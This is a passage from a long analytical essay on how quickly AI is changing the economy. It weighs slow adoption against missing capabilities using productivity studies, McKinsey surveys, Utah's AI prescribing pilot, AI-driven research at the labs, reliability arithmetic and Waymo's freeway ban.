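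Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the size of these hidden assets from share prices. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, the other $2 million may reflect the training and new procedures that came with them. After allowing for hidden assets connected with computers and software, they calculate in the published version of the paper that American productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. The effect of AI was still small then.

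This method assumes that investors value companies correctly, so during a bubble it would count excessive optimism as useful reorganisation. The J-curve is also easy to use as an excuse, because a firm that has wasted its money on AI has the same disappointing results in years 1 and 2 as one that will profit later. Weak results today are therefore compatible with large future effects from existing AI, but they are not evidence of them. They may instead mean that AI still lacks abilities firms need.

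### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they divide the process into four stages:

- *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods.
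- *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
- *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which adoption increases. It may require changes to organisations, social norms and laws.

Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review recent work, gives an example from law. A new version of a language model is an invention, and a better legal research tool that uses it is an innovation. Diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

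Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect the later stages to be slow, many of which Steve Newman sets out in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. One reason is that test scores overstate how useful AI is. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests memorised knowledge, and lawyers also need practical skills that are much harder to test.

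Deployment also takes time because developers can learn some things only by watching people use a product. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took about two decades because developers had to test each version on real roads. In addition, much of what an AI would need to know about a workplace is unwritten, secret or private.

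Safety concerns slow adoption further. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up a part of the work that was not causing the delay. Earlier software has already made many of the easy improvements, and what remains may depend on regulation or agreement among many organisations. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from not modernising it is obvious. In a lawsuit, both sides may use AI to produce more documents, which makes each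 lawyer more productive without settling the case any sooner.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They took ChatGPT's apparent growth from 100 million to only 200 million users in a year as a sign that growth was slowing, but by January 2026 OpenAI counted more than 800 million weekly users. They expect gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so fast and widespread reorganisation of firms would refute their argument, but AI completing week-long software tasks in 2026 does not.

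### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

People who expect faster change often point to how quickly AI has already spread. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent who used personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chatbots are cheap or free while computers were expensive, and that most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

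Competition could also speed up deployment. Newman suggests that new companies might ignore the usual caution, as Uber ignored taxi laws, and drive slower rivals out of business. This is most likely where customers can switch easily and mistakes do little harm, and less likely in a field like health care, where a new hospital cannot ignore the rules on medicines.

The most important objection for comparing scenarios is that a sufficiently capable AI could help to deploy itself. Sarma and colleagues report the argument that such systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their adoption. For example, an AI that learned a firm's unwritten procedures by watching its staff for a month would need far less help from consultants.

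But existing AI largely cannot learn on the job in this way. The argument is therefore a reason to expect rapid change after a breakthrough in continual learning, or after known methods come close to providing it. It gives little reason to expect the same from today's systems alone.

Slow adoption could considerably change the earlier example of office automation. Existing AI had a 10 percent chance of success there and AI with the breakthrough had a 40 percent chance, so the breakthrough route was more likely if the breakthrough's own probability was above 1/3. Suppose that slow adoption halves the first chance to 5 percent but leaves the second at 40 percent, because the better AI deploys itself. The threshold then falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.40 − 0.05), or about 14 percent, so slow adoption would be a reason to give more weight to the scenario that needs a breakthrough.

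Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that second assumption. They argue that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. A brilliant AI doctor would still need a licence, and a court would still have to decide who pays for its mistakes. If these limits reduced both chances equally, the threshold would stay at 1/3. Both sides are probably right about different obstacles. An AI that learns quickly could reduce the cost of training and integration, but legislators would still have to pass any new laws that deployment required.

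Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that gradual effects would not prove AI is like earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of the word "normal", since slow change can still lead to something new, but it doesn't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the pace of change.

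They also point to a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-writer of AI 2027, published in 2021 for the years up to 2026. His predictions about the technology proved remarkably accurate, but most of those about its social effects got even the direction wrong, as he has acknowledged. This is only one forecaster's record, but it is a reason to doubt that scenarios needing only existing capabilities are the safer predictions, since they consist almost entirely of claims about social effects.

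### Use and reorganisation in 2026

Surveys that measure AI use give a very different impression of adoption from surveys that measure changes to how people work. Individuals have taken up AI quickly. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reported that 80 percent of students at one elite American college were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release.

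Organisations have moved more slowly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, carried out in May and June.

| What respondents said about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| Regularly uses AI in at least one business function | 89% |
| Has moved beyond pilots to larger-scale use (among organisations using AI) | 44% |
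| Has gained at least some operating profit from AI | 37% |
| Has fundamentally redesigned work around AI (excluding the most successful users) | about 25% |
| Is one of those most successful users, with at least 5 percent of operating profit from AI | 6% |

The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, puts the share past the pilot stage at 46 percent in its report on McKinsey's September paper. Both figures leave out organisations that don't use AI, so only about four in ten of all the organisations surveyed have got past the pilot stage (0.89 × 0.44 ≈ 39 percent).

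The share reporting any effect on profit did not change from 2025 to 2026, although more organisations were using AI on a large scale. Yet 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Both can be true, because when AI saves an employee three hours a week, the firm gains only if that time goes into something it can sell. Checking the AI's work also takes time. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* cites research by the software company Workday, which found that 37 to 40 percent of the time AI supposedly saves is spent reviewing and correcting its output. The same article reports a February 2026 study from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, in which 80 percent of firms using AI saw no effect on productivity.

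Managers have also expected faster change than they got. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14 percent of respondents whose organisations used AI said that it had. The share expecting cuts in the next year had risen to 39 percent.

McKinsey's figures probably overstate adoption by ordinary firms. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion, which were much further ahead in adopting AI than smaller ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, small and medium-sized firms employ 60 percent of the world's workers and often lack the expertise and money to adopt AI. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising companies, so it has a commercial interest in concluding, as it does in its September paper, that "the tools are here.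 But the reorganization is not".

### OpenAI's capability overhang

The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for is often called a capability overhang. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) tries to measure it by comparing people who pay for the same $20-a-month version of ChatGPT. OpenAI counted each user's reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model writes before its answer. A "power user" at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user.

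Part of this gap exists because heavy users send more messages, but the power user also used almost three times as much reasoning per message as the typical user. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber, which suggests that people who understand the product find more to do with it. But an AI researcher also has more problems that need long reasoning than a florist does, and the florist might already be getting everything useful out of ChatGPT.

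The sevenfold figure therefore compares two groups of users and doesn't measure how much more the typical user could gain. OpenAI accepts that its measure is an imperfect proxy, but thinks the true gap is larger. It has an interest in that conclusion because the report promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments bring OpenAI's products into schools, hospitals and public offices.

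Companies that pay for ChatGPT's business version provide better evidence of an overhang. Among employees who used it at least once a month, 19 percent had never tried its data analysis and 14 percent had never used a reasoning model. Some of those who hadn't must have had work these tools could do.

Product design can sometimes quickly close the gap between what a model can do and what people use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor note that, almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. In August 2025, OpenAI began switching users to a reasoning model automatically when a question called for it, and use rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. But a software update can't make organizational changes, such as redesigning an insurer's claims department.

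### Computing power

Even if every firm wanted to use AI heavily tomorrow, there might not be enough chips to run it. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that the computing power available for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026. Epoch expects this growth to slow. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of only about 2.5 a year.

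By OpenAI's comparison, a typical subscriber who started to use as much reasoning as today's power user would need seven times as much computing power. Capacity that grows 4.6-fold a year takes roughly 15 months to grow sevenfold (log 7 ÷ log 4.6 ≈ 1.28 years). At 2.5-fold a year, it takes a little over two years. The extra chips would also have to serve new users and larger models, so the real wait could be longer. Still, this is a delay of years, whereas the factories took decades.

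The causes of shortages have changed. In 2023 the main problem was joining Nvidia's processors to their memory, which only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could do on the necessary scale, and buyers reportedly waited up to 11 months for a server. By October 2025, Microsoft had chips it couldn't use because it lacked data centres with electricity. A new American power plant now typically takes about five years from the request for a grid connection to the start of operation, up from less than two in 2008. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects worth about $130 billion.

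McKinsey expects the next limits to be applications, skills and the organisation of work. If the main limit is now organisational, more chips will not help most firms much. Only about 20 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. But costs had held back coding agents about three times as often among the most successful users as among the rest, which suggests that computing power matters more once a firm has reorganised.

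### Regulation and Utah's prescribing pilot

The International AI Safety Report says that medical AI systems as accurate as human doctors in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely. Coding assistants, which need no approval, became common among programmers within one to four years of their release.

Utah is trying a faster approach. An AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions there on 5 October without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision after it is made, and then checks only a weekly sample.

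These stages depend on the number of patients, not on elapsed time. With ten new patients a day, the company would reach the last stage in 50 days. Under the same rules, it would take almost ten years for a disease with one new patient a week.

Five hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare harms. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 200, the chance of seeing no cases among 500 would be 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 percent, so doctors would probably see at least one. If it harmed one in 5,000, the chance of seeing none would be about 90 percent. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but few regulators would accept it for heart drugs. A better model would probably harm fewer people, but doctors would need more patients to confirm that the harm was that rare.

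Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. The two pilots show that a government can let AI do part of a doctor's job without waiting for a breakthrough, but these first permissions are narrow. Companies would have to repeat the process for many conditions and in many states to expand from acne to general practice.

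### AI research inside the laboratories

Some important uses of AI don't need broad adoption. An AI company can use its own models for research as soon as they work, without persuading customers or getting a licence. The scenario in AI 2027 depends on AI companies using their models this way.

Anthropic's figures suggest that adoption under these conditions can be very fast. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing showing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

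These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, with 30 days of programming and 70 of waiting for experiments to run. If programming becomes 45 times faster, the programming takes less than a day, but the whole project still takes about 71 days, so progress is only 1.4 times as fast. The 26 percent figure also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company sells Claude to other firms for this kind of work.

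In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

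A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have been referring to newer models than the October report covered, or he may have meant that AI now does much of the work. The October report is stronger evidence than an interview because it measured whether the rate of progress had changed.

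The laboratories' experience therefore supports only part of AI 2027's argument. Laboratories can hand research work over to AI within months, far faster than hospitals or insurers can. It is still uncertain whether this has made AI progress much faster, because experiments need computing power and people still direct much of the work. If it does, existing capabilities will improve faster for everyone, including firms that have barely started to use the systems they already have.

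### Harm by a few skilled users

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to intervene. Their argument works well for risks that need many institutions to cooperate. Slopworld, for example, requires that architects' clients, hospitals, newspapers and armies all adopt bad AI. But a single criminal group can adopt a hacking tool in an afternoon, without a regulator's approval.

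The tools available to such a group have improved quickly. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-step attacks on test networks by itself. The same attacks would take human professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Slow adoption can make these attacks more damaging, because defenders have to adopt new tools too. Suppose 20 criminal groups start using an AI that finds weaknesses in hospital computers, and another AI can repair those weaknesses. If 60 percent of a country's 1,000 hospitals install the repair tool within two years, which would be quick for hospitals, the criminals still have 400 targets. According to McKinsey, about a third of organisations have no formal process even for checking their own AI systems for security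 risks before using them.

The ability to cause harm does not mean someone will use it successfully. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI manipulation of elections has not happened as many people predicted, although tools for producing convincing text and images were widely available. Criminals who break into a hospital must still collect a ransom and avoid arrest. But criminal groups have often solved these problems, so their campaign could begin without the reorganisation that has held back most firms.

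## Is slow adoption a deployment problem or a sign of missing capabilities?

Most firms have gained little from AI so far. They may be slow to reorganise, in which case existing systems will have much larger effects as firms catch up. Or AI may still be unable to do most jobs well enough, in which case large changes will require better systems.

We can't tell from today's usage figures alone whether slow adoption is a deployment problem or a sign of missing capabilities. The share of work that AI does is the share it could do multiplied by the fraction of that work firms give it. AI would do 10 percent of office work if it could do 40 percent and firms used it for a quarter of that, or if it could do 12.5 percent and firms used it for four fifths of that. If AI stopped improving, its share could still grow to 40 percent in the first case, but only to 12.5 percent in the second. Several writers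 on AI have therefore asked how much would still change if progress stopped today.

### Bricken's claim and Patel's reply

In a 2025 interview, Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said that even if progress totally stalled, we should expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years. He thought these tasks were so valuable, and data about them so easy to collect, that companies would train models to do them. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel thought that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped then.

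Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast. He asked them to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. He still hired people for this work, and since he made that decision himself, cautious management can't have been the reason.

Patel's explanation was that the models did not learn on the job. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked. A model could pick up his style after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

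The two predictions differ less than they seem to, because Bricken's was about tasks and Patel's was about jobs. Patel agreed that AI would take over many tasks. Suppose AI can do seven of a bookkeeper's ten equally long tasks. A firm with ten bookkeepers could keep three, or it could keep all ten and serve more clients.

His limit of 25 percent also allows for major disruption. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) cites an estimate that competition from Chinese exports cost the United States 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007. If about half of 150 million American workers have white-collar jobs, losing 10 percent of those jobs would eliminate 7.5 million, roughly four times as many.

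### What could firms do with a frozen model?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models would still transform the economy if they never improved beyond their 2025 level, because people would build their work around what the models could do, even if the models didn't fit neatly into existing jobs. For example, he suggested that Patel could have given a model a curated set of his past edits at the start of each session. He compared this to a saxophone teacher who could give a student a library of notes and let the same student start afresh as often as necessary.

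Mowshowitz also pointed out how much effort people put into training one another. After college, an American doctor spends four years at medical school and four more as a resident. Hardly any firm puts as much into preparing an AI for one job, and he thought this was sensible while models were improving so fast.

Suppose a firm can spend $1 million adapting a model to its claims department and would then save $100,000 a month. The firm loses $400,000 if a new model makes the adaptation obsolete after six months, but gains $5 million if the model stays the best available for five years. Rapid progress can therefore slow deployment, and firms would have less reason to wait if progress stopped. Adoption in 2026 may be a poor guide to how much firms would eventually use existing models in that case.

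Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, agreed with Patel that mass automation of white-collar work would need further progress. But he thought Patel's own tasks probably needed only some extra training on examples, and that nobody had yet made an easy-to-use product for that training. If so, a deployment problem was holding up those tasks, rather than the missing ability Patel blamed.

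For most other useful work, Greenblatt thought AI did lack necessary abilities, but that learning on the job was usually not one of them. In mid-2025, AI could not match a software engineer who had three hours for a task, mostly because it got confused or handled long tasks badly. Later progress supports him, at least in software. By November 2026, AI could complete well-specified tasks that take a person about a week, although it still did not learn on the job as people do.

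The answer also depends on which parts of AI development stop. Bricken assumes that companies can still train models on new data from each job after progress stalls. Mowshowitz assumes they can still build new tools and occasionally retrain a model. If training continues, the models will gain abilities they lack now, so Bricken's prediction is an extrapolation scenario. Only a scenario in which the models never change tests what existing capabilities can do, and much of Bricken's argument doesn't apply to it.

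Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, broadly agreed with Patel about the models of 2025 but doubted that a missing ability would stay missing for long. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could write code better than any human, it would speed up AI research so much that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the year. The first version of on-the-job learning could be clumsy. In AI 2027, companies first give their models extra training every week, and eventually every day, partly on data from real work.

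### How Patel changed his mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel called slow diffusion an excuse for missing abilities. He argued that firms would adopt an AI that could really do an employee's job faster than they hire people, because it could read all of a firm's documents in minutes and share what other copies had learned. A firm would also know how good the AI was before hiring it, which is hard to know about a person.

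There is a serious objection to the comparison with electricity. Factory owners had to put up new buildings to get the most from electric motors, but an AI that worked like an employee could take over an existing job without any redesign. The objection is weaker where the law requires a licensed person to do the job, and it doesn't apply to today's AI, which is useful but doesn't work like an employee.

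Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about both diffusion and continual learning early in 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei thought the lack of human-style learning probably didn't matter. He placed a model's ability to learn from what it reads during a session somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning.

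On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he explained that he still believed models lacked basic learning abilities and that this made them less productive.

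| Question | Patel in June 2025 | Patel in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the latest models replace his video editor? | No | No |
| When will AI catch up with people? | Even odds of learning on the job as well as a person by 2032 | At least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| What will drive progress? | More computing power until about 2030, then slower gains from better algorithms | AI that does AI research and fits years of progress into one |

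Patel therefore still thought the abilities were missing, but he had changed his view of how soon they would arrive. His new argument was close to the one Kokotajlo had made to him in June 2025. His change of mind is a reason to give more weight to scenarios that need better AI, but it doesn't support Bricken's claim about a world where progress stalls.

AI's sudden success with well-defined problems in mathematics was mainly what persuaded Patel. Mathematicians also want new concepts and theories, which AI had shown little ability to produce. Patel thinks AI companies need such theories much less, because a training method is valuable to them if it measurably works. His example is the transformer, which Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, believes people could have invented two years earlier. A persistent AI that tried many combinations of known ideas might find the next such design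 sooner.

One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is choosing what to measure, because an AI can raise its score without gaining the ability the score is meant to measure. Patel suggested measuring abilities that matter under any design, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That is a good test of fast learning, but players see their mistakes in a game almost at once. An AI bookkeeper might learn of an error only when the tax office writes a year later, so an AI that learns games quickly might still be unable to learn bookkeeping on the job.

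### Freezing progress in 2025 or 2026

Patel's figure of 25 percent referred to the models of June 2025, such as Claude 4 Opus. Firms in December 2026 can use far better ones, so the effects should be larger if progress stopped now than if it had stopped then. Patel's figure could therefore have been right for 2025 and still be too low for 2026.

Nobody can check the 2025 prediction directly, because AI progress didn't stop. If a quarter of white-collar jobs disappear by 2030, models released after June 2025 may be the cause. If the jobs remain, firms may have put off reorganising because they expected better models.

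At the end of 2025, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton (2025) that AI development could stop that day and there would still be "10 years of disruption as we figure stuff out". He later wrote in *The Overhang*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were already enough to transform large parts of the economy.

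One of Mollick's examples was a 3D reconstruction of the Italian writer Umberto Eco's library. Fable 5.1 worked from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues, without a floor plan. It placed about 5,000 books among 27,000 spaces on the shelves and labelled each as certain, a guess or unknown. Mollick estimates that such projects would have taken people weeks. When he asked GPT-6 Astra for a book trailer, he discovered by accident that it could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program. Firms can't plan around abilities that even a specialist doesn't know about.

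Mollick's examples are strong evidence that people underuse existing AI, but weaker evidence that it could run a department. He could enjoy the library even if some books were on the wrong shelves, and he needed only one good trailer, whereas an insurer has to settle thousands of claims correctly every week.

### Reliability

The software engineer Andre Infante distinguishes a model's ceiling, the hardest task it can sometimes do, from its floor, the easiest task it sometimes gets wrong. The two are usually fairly close in people, but language models can solve difficult scientific problems and then make a mistake we would expect from a child.

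A model can perform well on average and still do badly on some cases. Suppose a model settles 97 percent of an insurer's simple claims correctly. If it always fails on the same kinds of claim, the insurer can give those to a person and leave the rest to the model.

Now suppose the mistakes are scattered, so that the model has a 3 percent chance of getting any claim wrong. It then has about an 86 percent chance (0.97⁵) of settling five claims in a row correctly. The insurer can't tell in advance which claims will go wrong, so a person has to check them all.

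FrontierCode 2.0, which the software company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests reliability at a professional level by grading AI-written changes to software on whether the people who maintain the project would accept them. A change can work and still fail because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the program. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest of the models compared in Anthropic's announcement of it. Maintainers reject many changes by human programmers too, so the score doesn't mean that AI is half as good as a person. But a firm whose AI produces unacceptable changes about half the time has to keep people who can identify them.

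Infante uses a simple model of a translation firm to show how reliability affects jobs. A translator who earns $60 an hour needs 300 hours for a book of 5,000 sentences, which costs $18,000. Checking a machine translation takes 100 hours and costs $6,000, and the translator then has to redo the wrong sentences. The firm can also publish the machine's work unchecked, but each wrong sentence then costs it $50 in lost business. If e is the share of sentences the machine gets wrong, and a wrong sentence takes as long to redo as to translate from scratch, the costs are:

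machine with human checking = 6,000 + 18,000 × e

machine alone = 5,000 × 50 × e = 250,000 × e

| Sentences the machine gets right | Translator alone | Machine with checking | Machine alone | Hours of human work in the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18,000 | $18,600 | $175,000 | 300 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
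| 98% | $18,000 | $6,360 | $5,000 | 0 |

As the machine's accuracy rises from 50 to 97 percent, the firm needs steadily less human work for each book, though it might employ more translators if cheaper books sell better. Between 97 and 98 percent, it no longer needs translators. An economist who looked at the firm just before that change could easily blame slow adoption, although the firm was using the machine as much as it sensibly could.

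Some uses of AI don't have to wait for better reliability. In the model, if a wrong sentence cost the publisher only $1, publishing unchecked would be the cheapest choice even if half the sentences were wrong, because the mistakes would cost only $2,500. Vastum, the architecture company in Slopworld, is in a similar position because its tenants suffer from its mistakes. So are the criminals who attack hospitals, because they can try another hospital if an attack fails. Unreliable AI therefore limits these two scenarios much less than it limits honest firms that suffer from their own mistakes.

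### From slower developers to faster research

In METR's first trial of AI's effect on programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

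The developers had access to AI and used it, so slow adoption doesn't explain the result. The trial is good evidence that the tools of early 2025 lacked something these developers needed, but we can infer little from it about the models of December 2026.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes METR's newer evidence, which comes from an 11-week investigation inside the company. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. This evidence is much more informative than the figures on how much code AI writes, because it measures the pace of progress itself.

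The details are hard for outsiders to examine. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had put the gain at about half that. Such estimates shouldn't be taken literally, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI was helping them. But Anthropic's staff already knew how to use AI and had every reason to do so, and a better model still seemed to help them a great deal. This suggests that the earlier model's limitations had been holding them back, although they had also had a few more months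 of practice.

The investigation strongly affected forecasts. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo now expects AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027. Like Patel's forecast, this one is about better AI, not about wider use of the AI that firms already have.

### Waymo and the freeways

A missing ability can also look like a regulatory barrier. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

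California issued its order because the cars had failed to recognise a closed road and a police roadblock, though a survey of what holds driverless cars back might count this case as regulation. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, including where the order had no force. The company may have wanted to protect its reputation, but its decision suggests that the order was not the only obstacle. By the end of November, it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

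In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. They continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. But an average can hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly and almost every human driver would handle correctly, and a regulator may care more about that situation than about the average. Infante notes that Waymo gave its first demonstration drives around 2010 and needed about fifteen years to make mistakes rare enough to remove the safety driver.

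To tell whether a rule or a missing ability is holding back adoption, we can ask what would happen if the rule disappeared. Without California's order, the cars would still have trouble with closed roads. If their software were fixed, the state would have much less reason to keep them off the freeways. By contrast, the law is the constraint for an AI that can already prescribe acne cream safely but is legal only in Utah, because a better model would not change the law in the other 49 states.

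### Observations that would settle the question

The most direct test is to follow firms that keep using the same model. If deployment is the main problem, the benefits should keep growing for years as firms train their staff and redesign their work. If missing capabilities are the main problem, the benefits should soon level off, then jump when a better model arrives.

| Observation | If deployment is the main problem | If abilities are missing |
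|---|---|---|
| Firms keep the same model for three years | Benefits keep growing | Benefits soon level off |
| Firms switch to a better model but change nothing else | Little happens at first | Benefits rise quickly |
| New firms design all their work around existing AI | They need far fewer people than older rivals | They hire people for much the same tasks |
| Firms repeat a failed project with better data and trained staff | It usually succeeds | It usually fails in the same way |

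Along with a new model, a release brings publicity and often a better product, as when OpenAI began choosing reasoning models for its users automatically. Use might jump after a release because of the new design alone. To isolate the model's effect, researchers could compare firms that keep using the same downloadable model on their own computers, where its developer can't replace it, with similar firms that switch to a newer model but keep the same software around it.

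The absence of a jump wouldn't prove that abilities were sufficient either. Infante's translation firm saves money only gradually while the machine improves from 50 to 97 percent. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes similar work by Alex Imas and co-authors, who argue that the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on when it becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within a firm. If a model passed only the first threshold, firms would get help with many tasks but still need people to organise them.

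Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette that only about a third of firms' experiments with AI succeed. He blames clumsy implementation, such as faulty data and a lack of formal training, which leaves employees using AI "like glorified Google". He and the consulting firm Accenture estimate that AI can already automate or assist with 41 percent of all work tasks. But an experiment can also fail because the model isn't good enough, and managers may not be able to tell which was the cause. Repeating some of the failed experiments with the same model, clean data and trained staff would show how many of them failed because of poor implementation.

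New firms would provide especially clear evidence because they have no old procedures to protect. Suppose a new accounting firm uses only the models of December 2026 and serves 1,000 clients with five people, while an older rival needs fifty. The older firm's problem would then be deployment. But if the new firm also needed fifty people, most of them correcting the AI's work and reminding it what each client wanted, Patel's explanation would look much stronger.

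## How often do expected breakthroughs arrive?

Some of the abilities AI still lacks may need new methods, so the chance of large changes depends partly on how often new methods arrive. Ten years without a relevant breakthrough is fairly likely if one comes every twenty years on average, but very unlikely if one comes every two. Researchers have tried to estimate this rate by measuring sudden jumps in other technologies and by checking old forecasts against what happened.

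### Sudden jumps in other technologies

To learn whether AI is likely to leap ahead suddenly, the research group AI Impacts collected cases in which other technologies seemed to have done so. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the length of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each trend, the researchers estimated the usual rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new record came.

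In their example, a measure is at 600 units and rising by 2 units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken a hundred years, so the new record is 95 years early. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a hundred years of progress, and "robust" if it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend.

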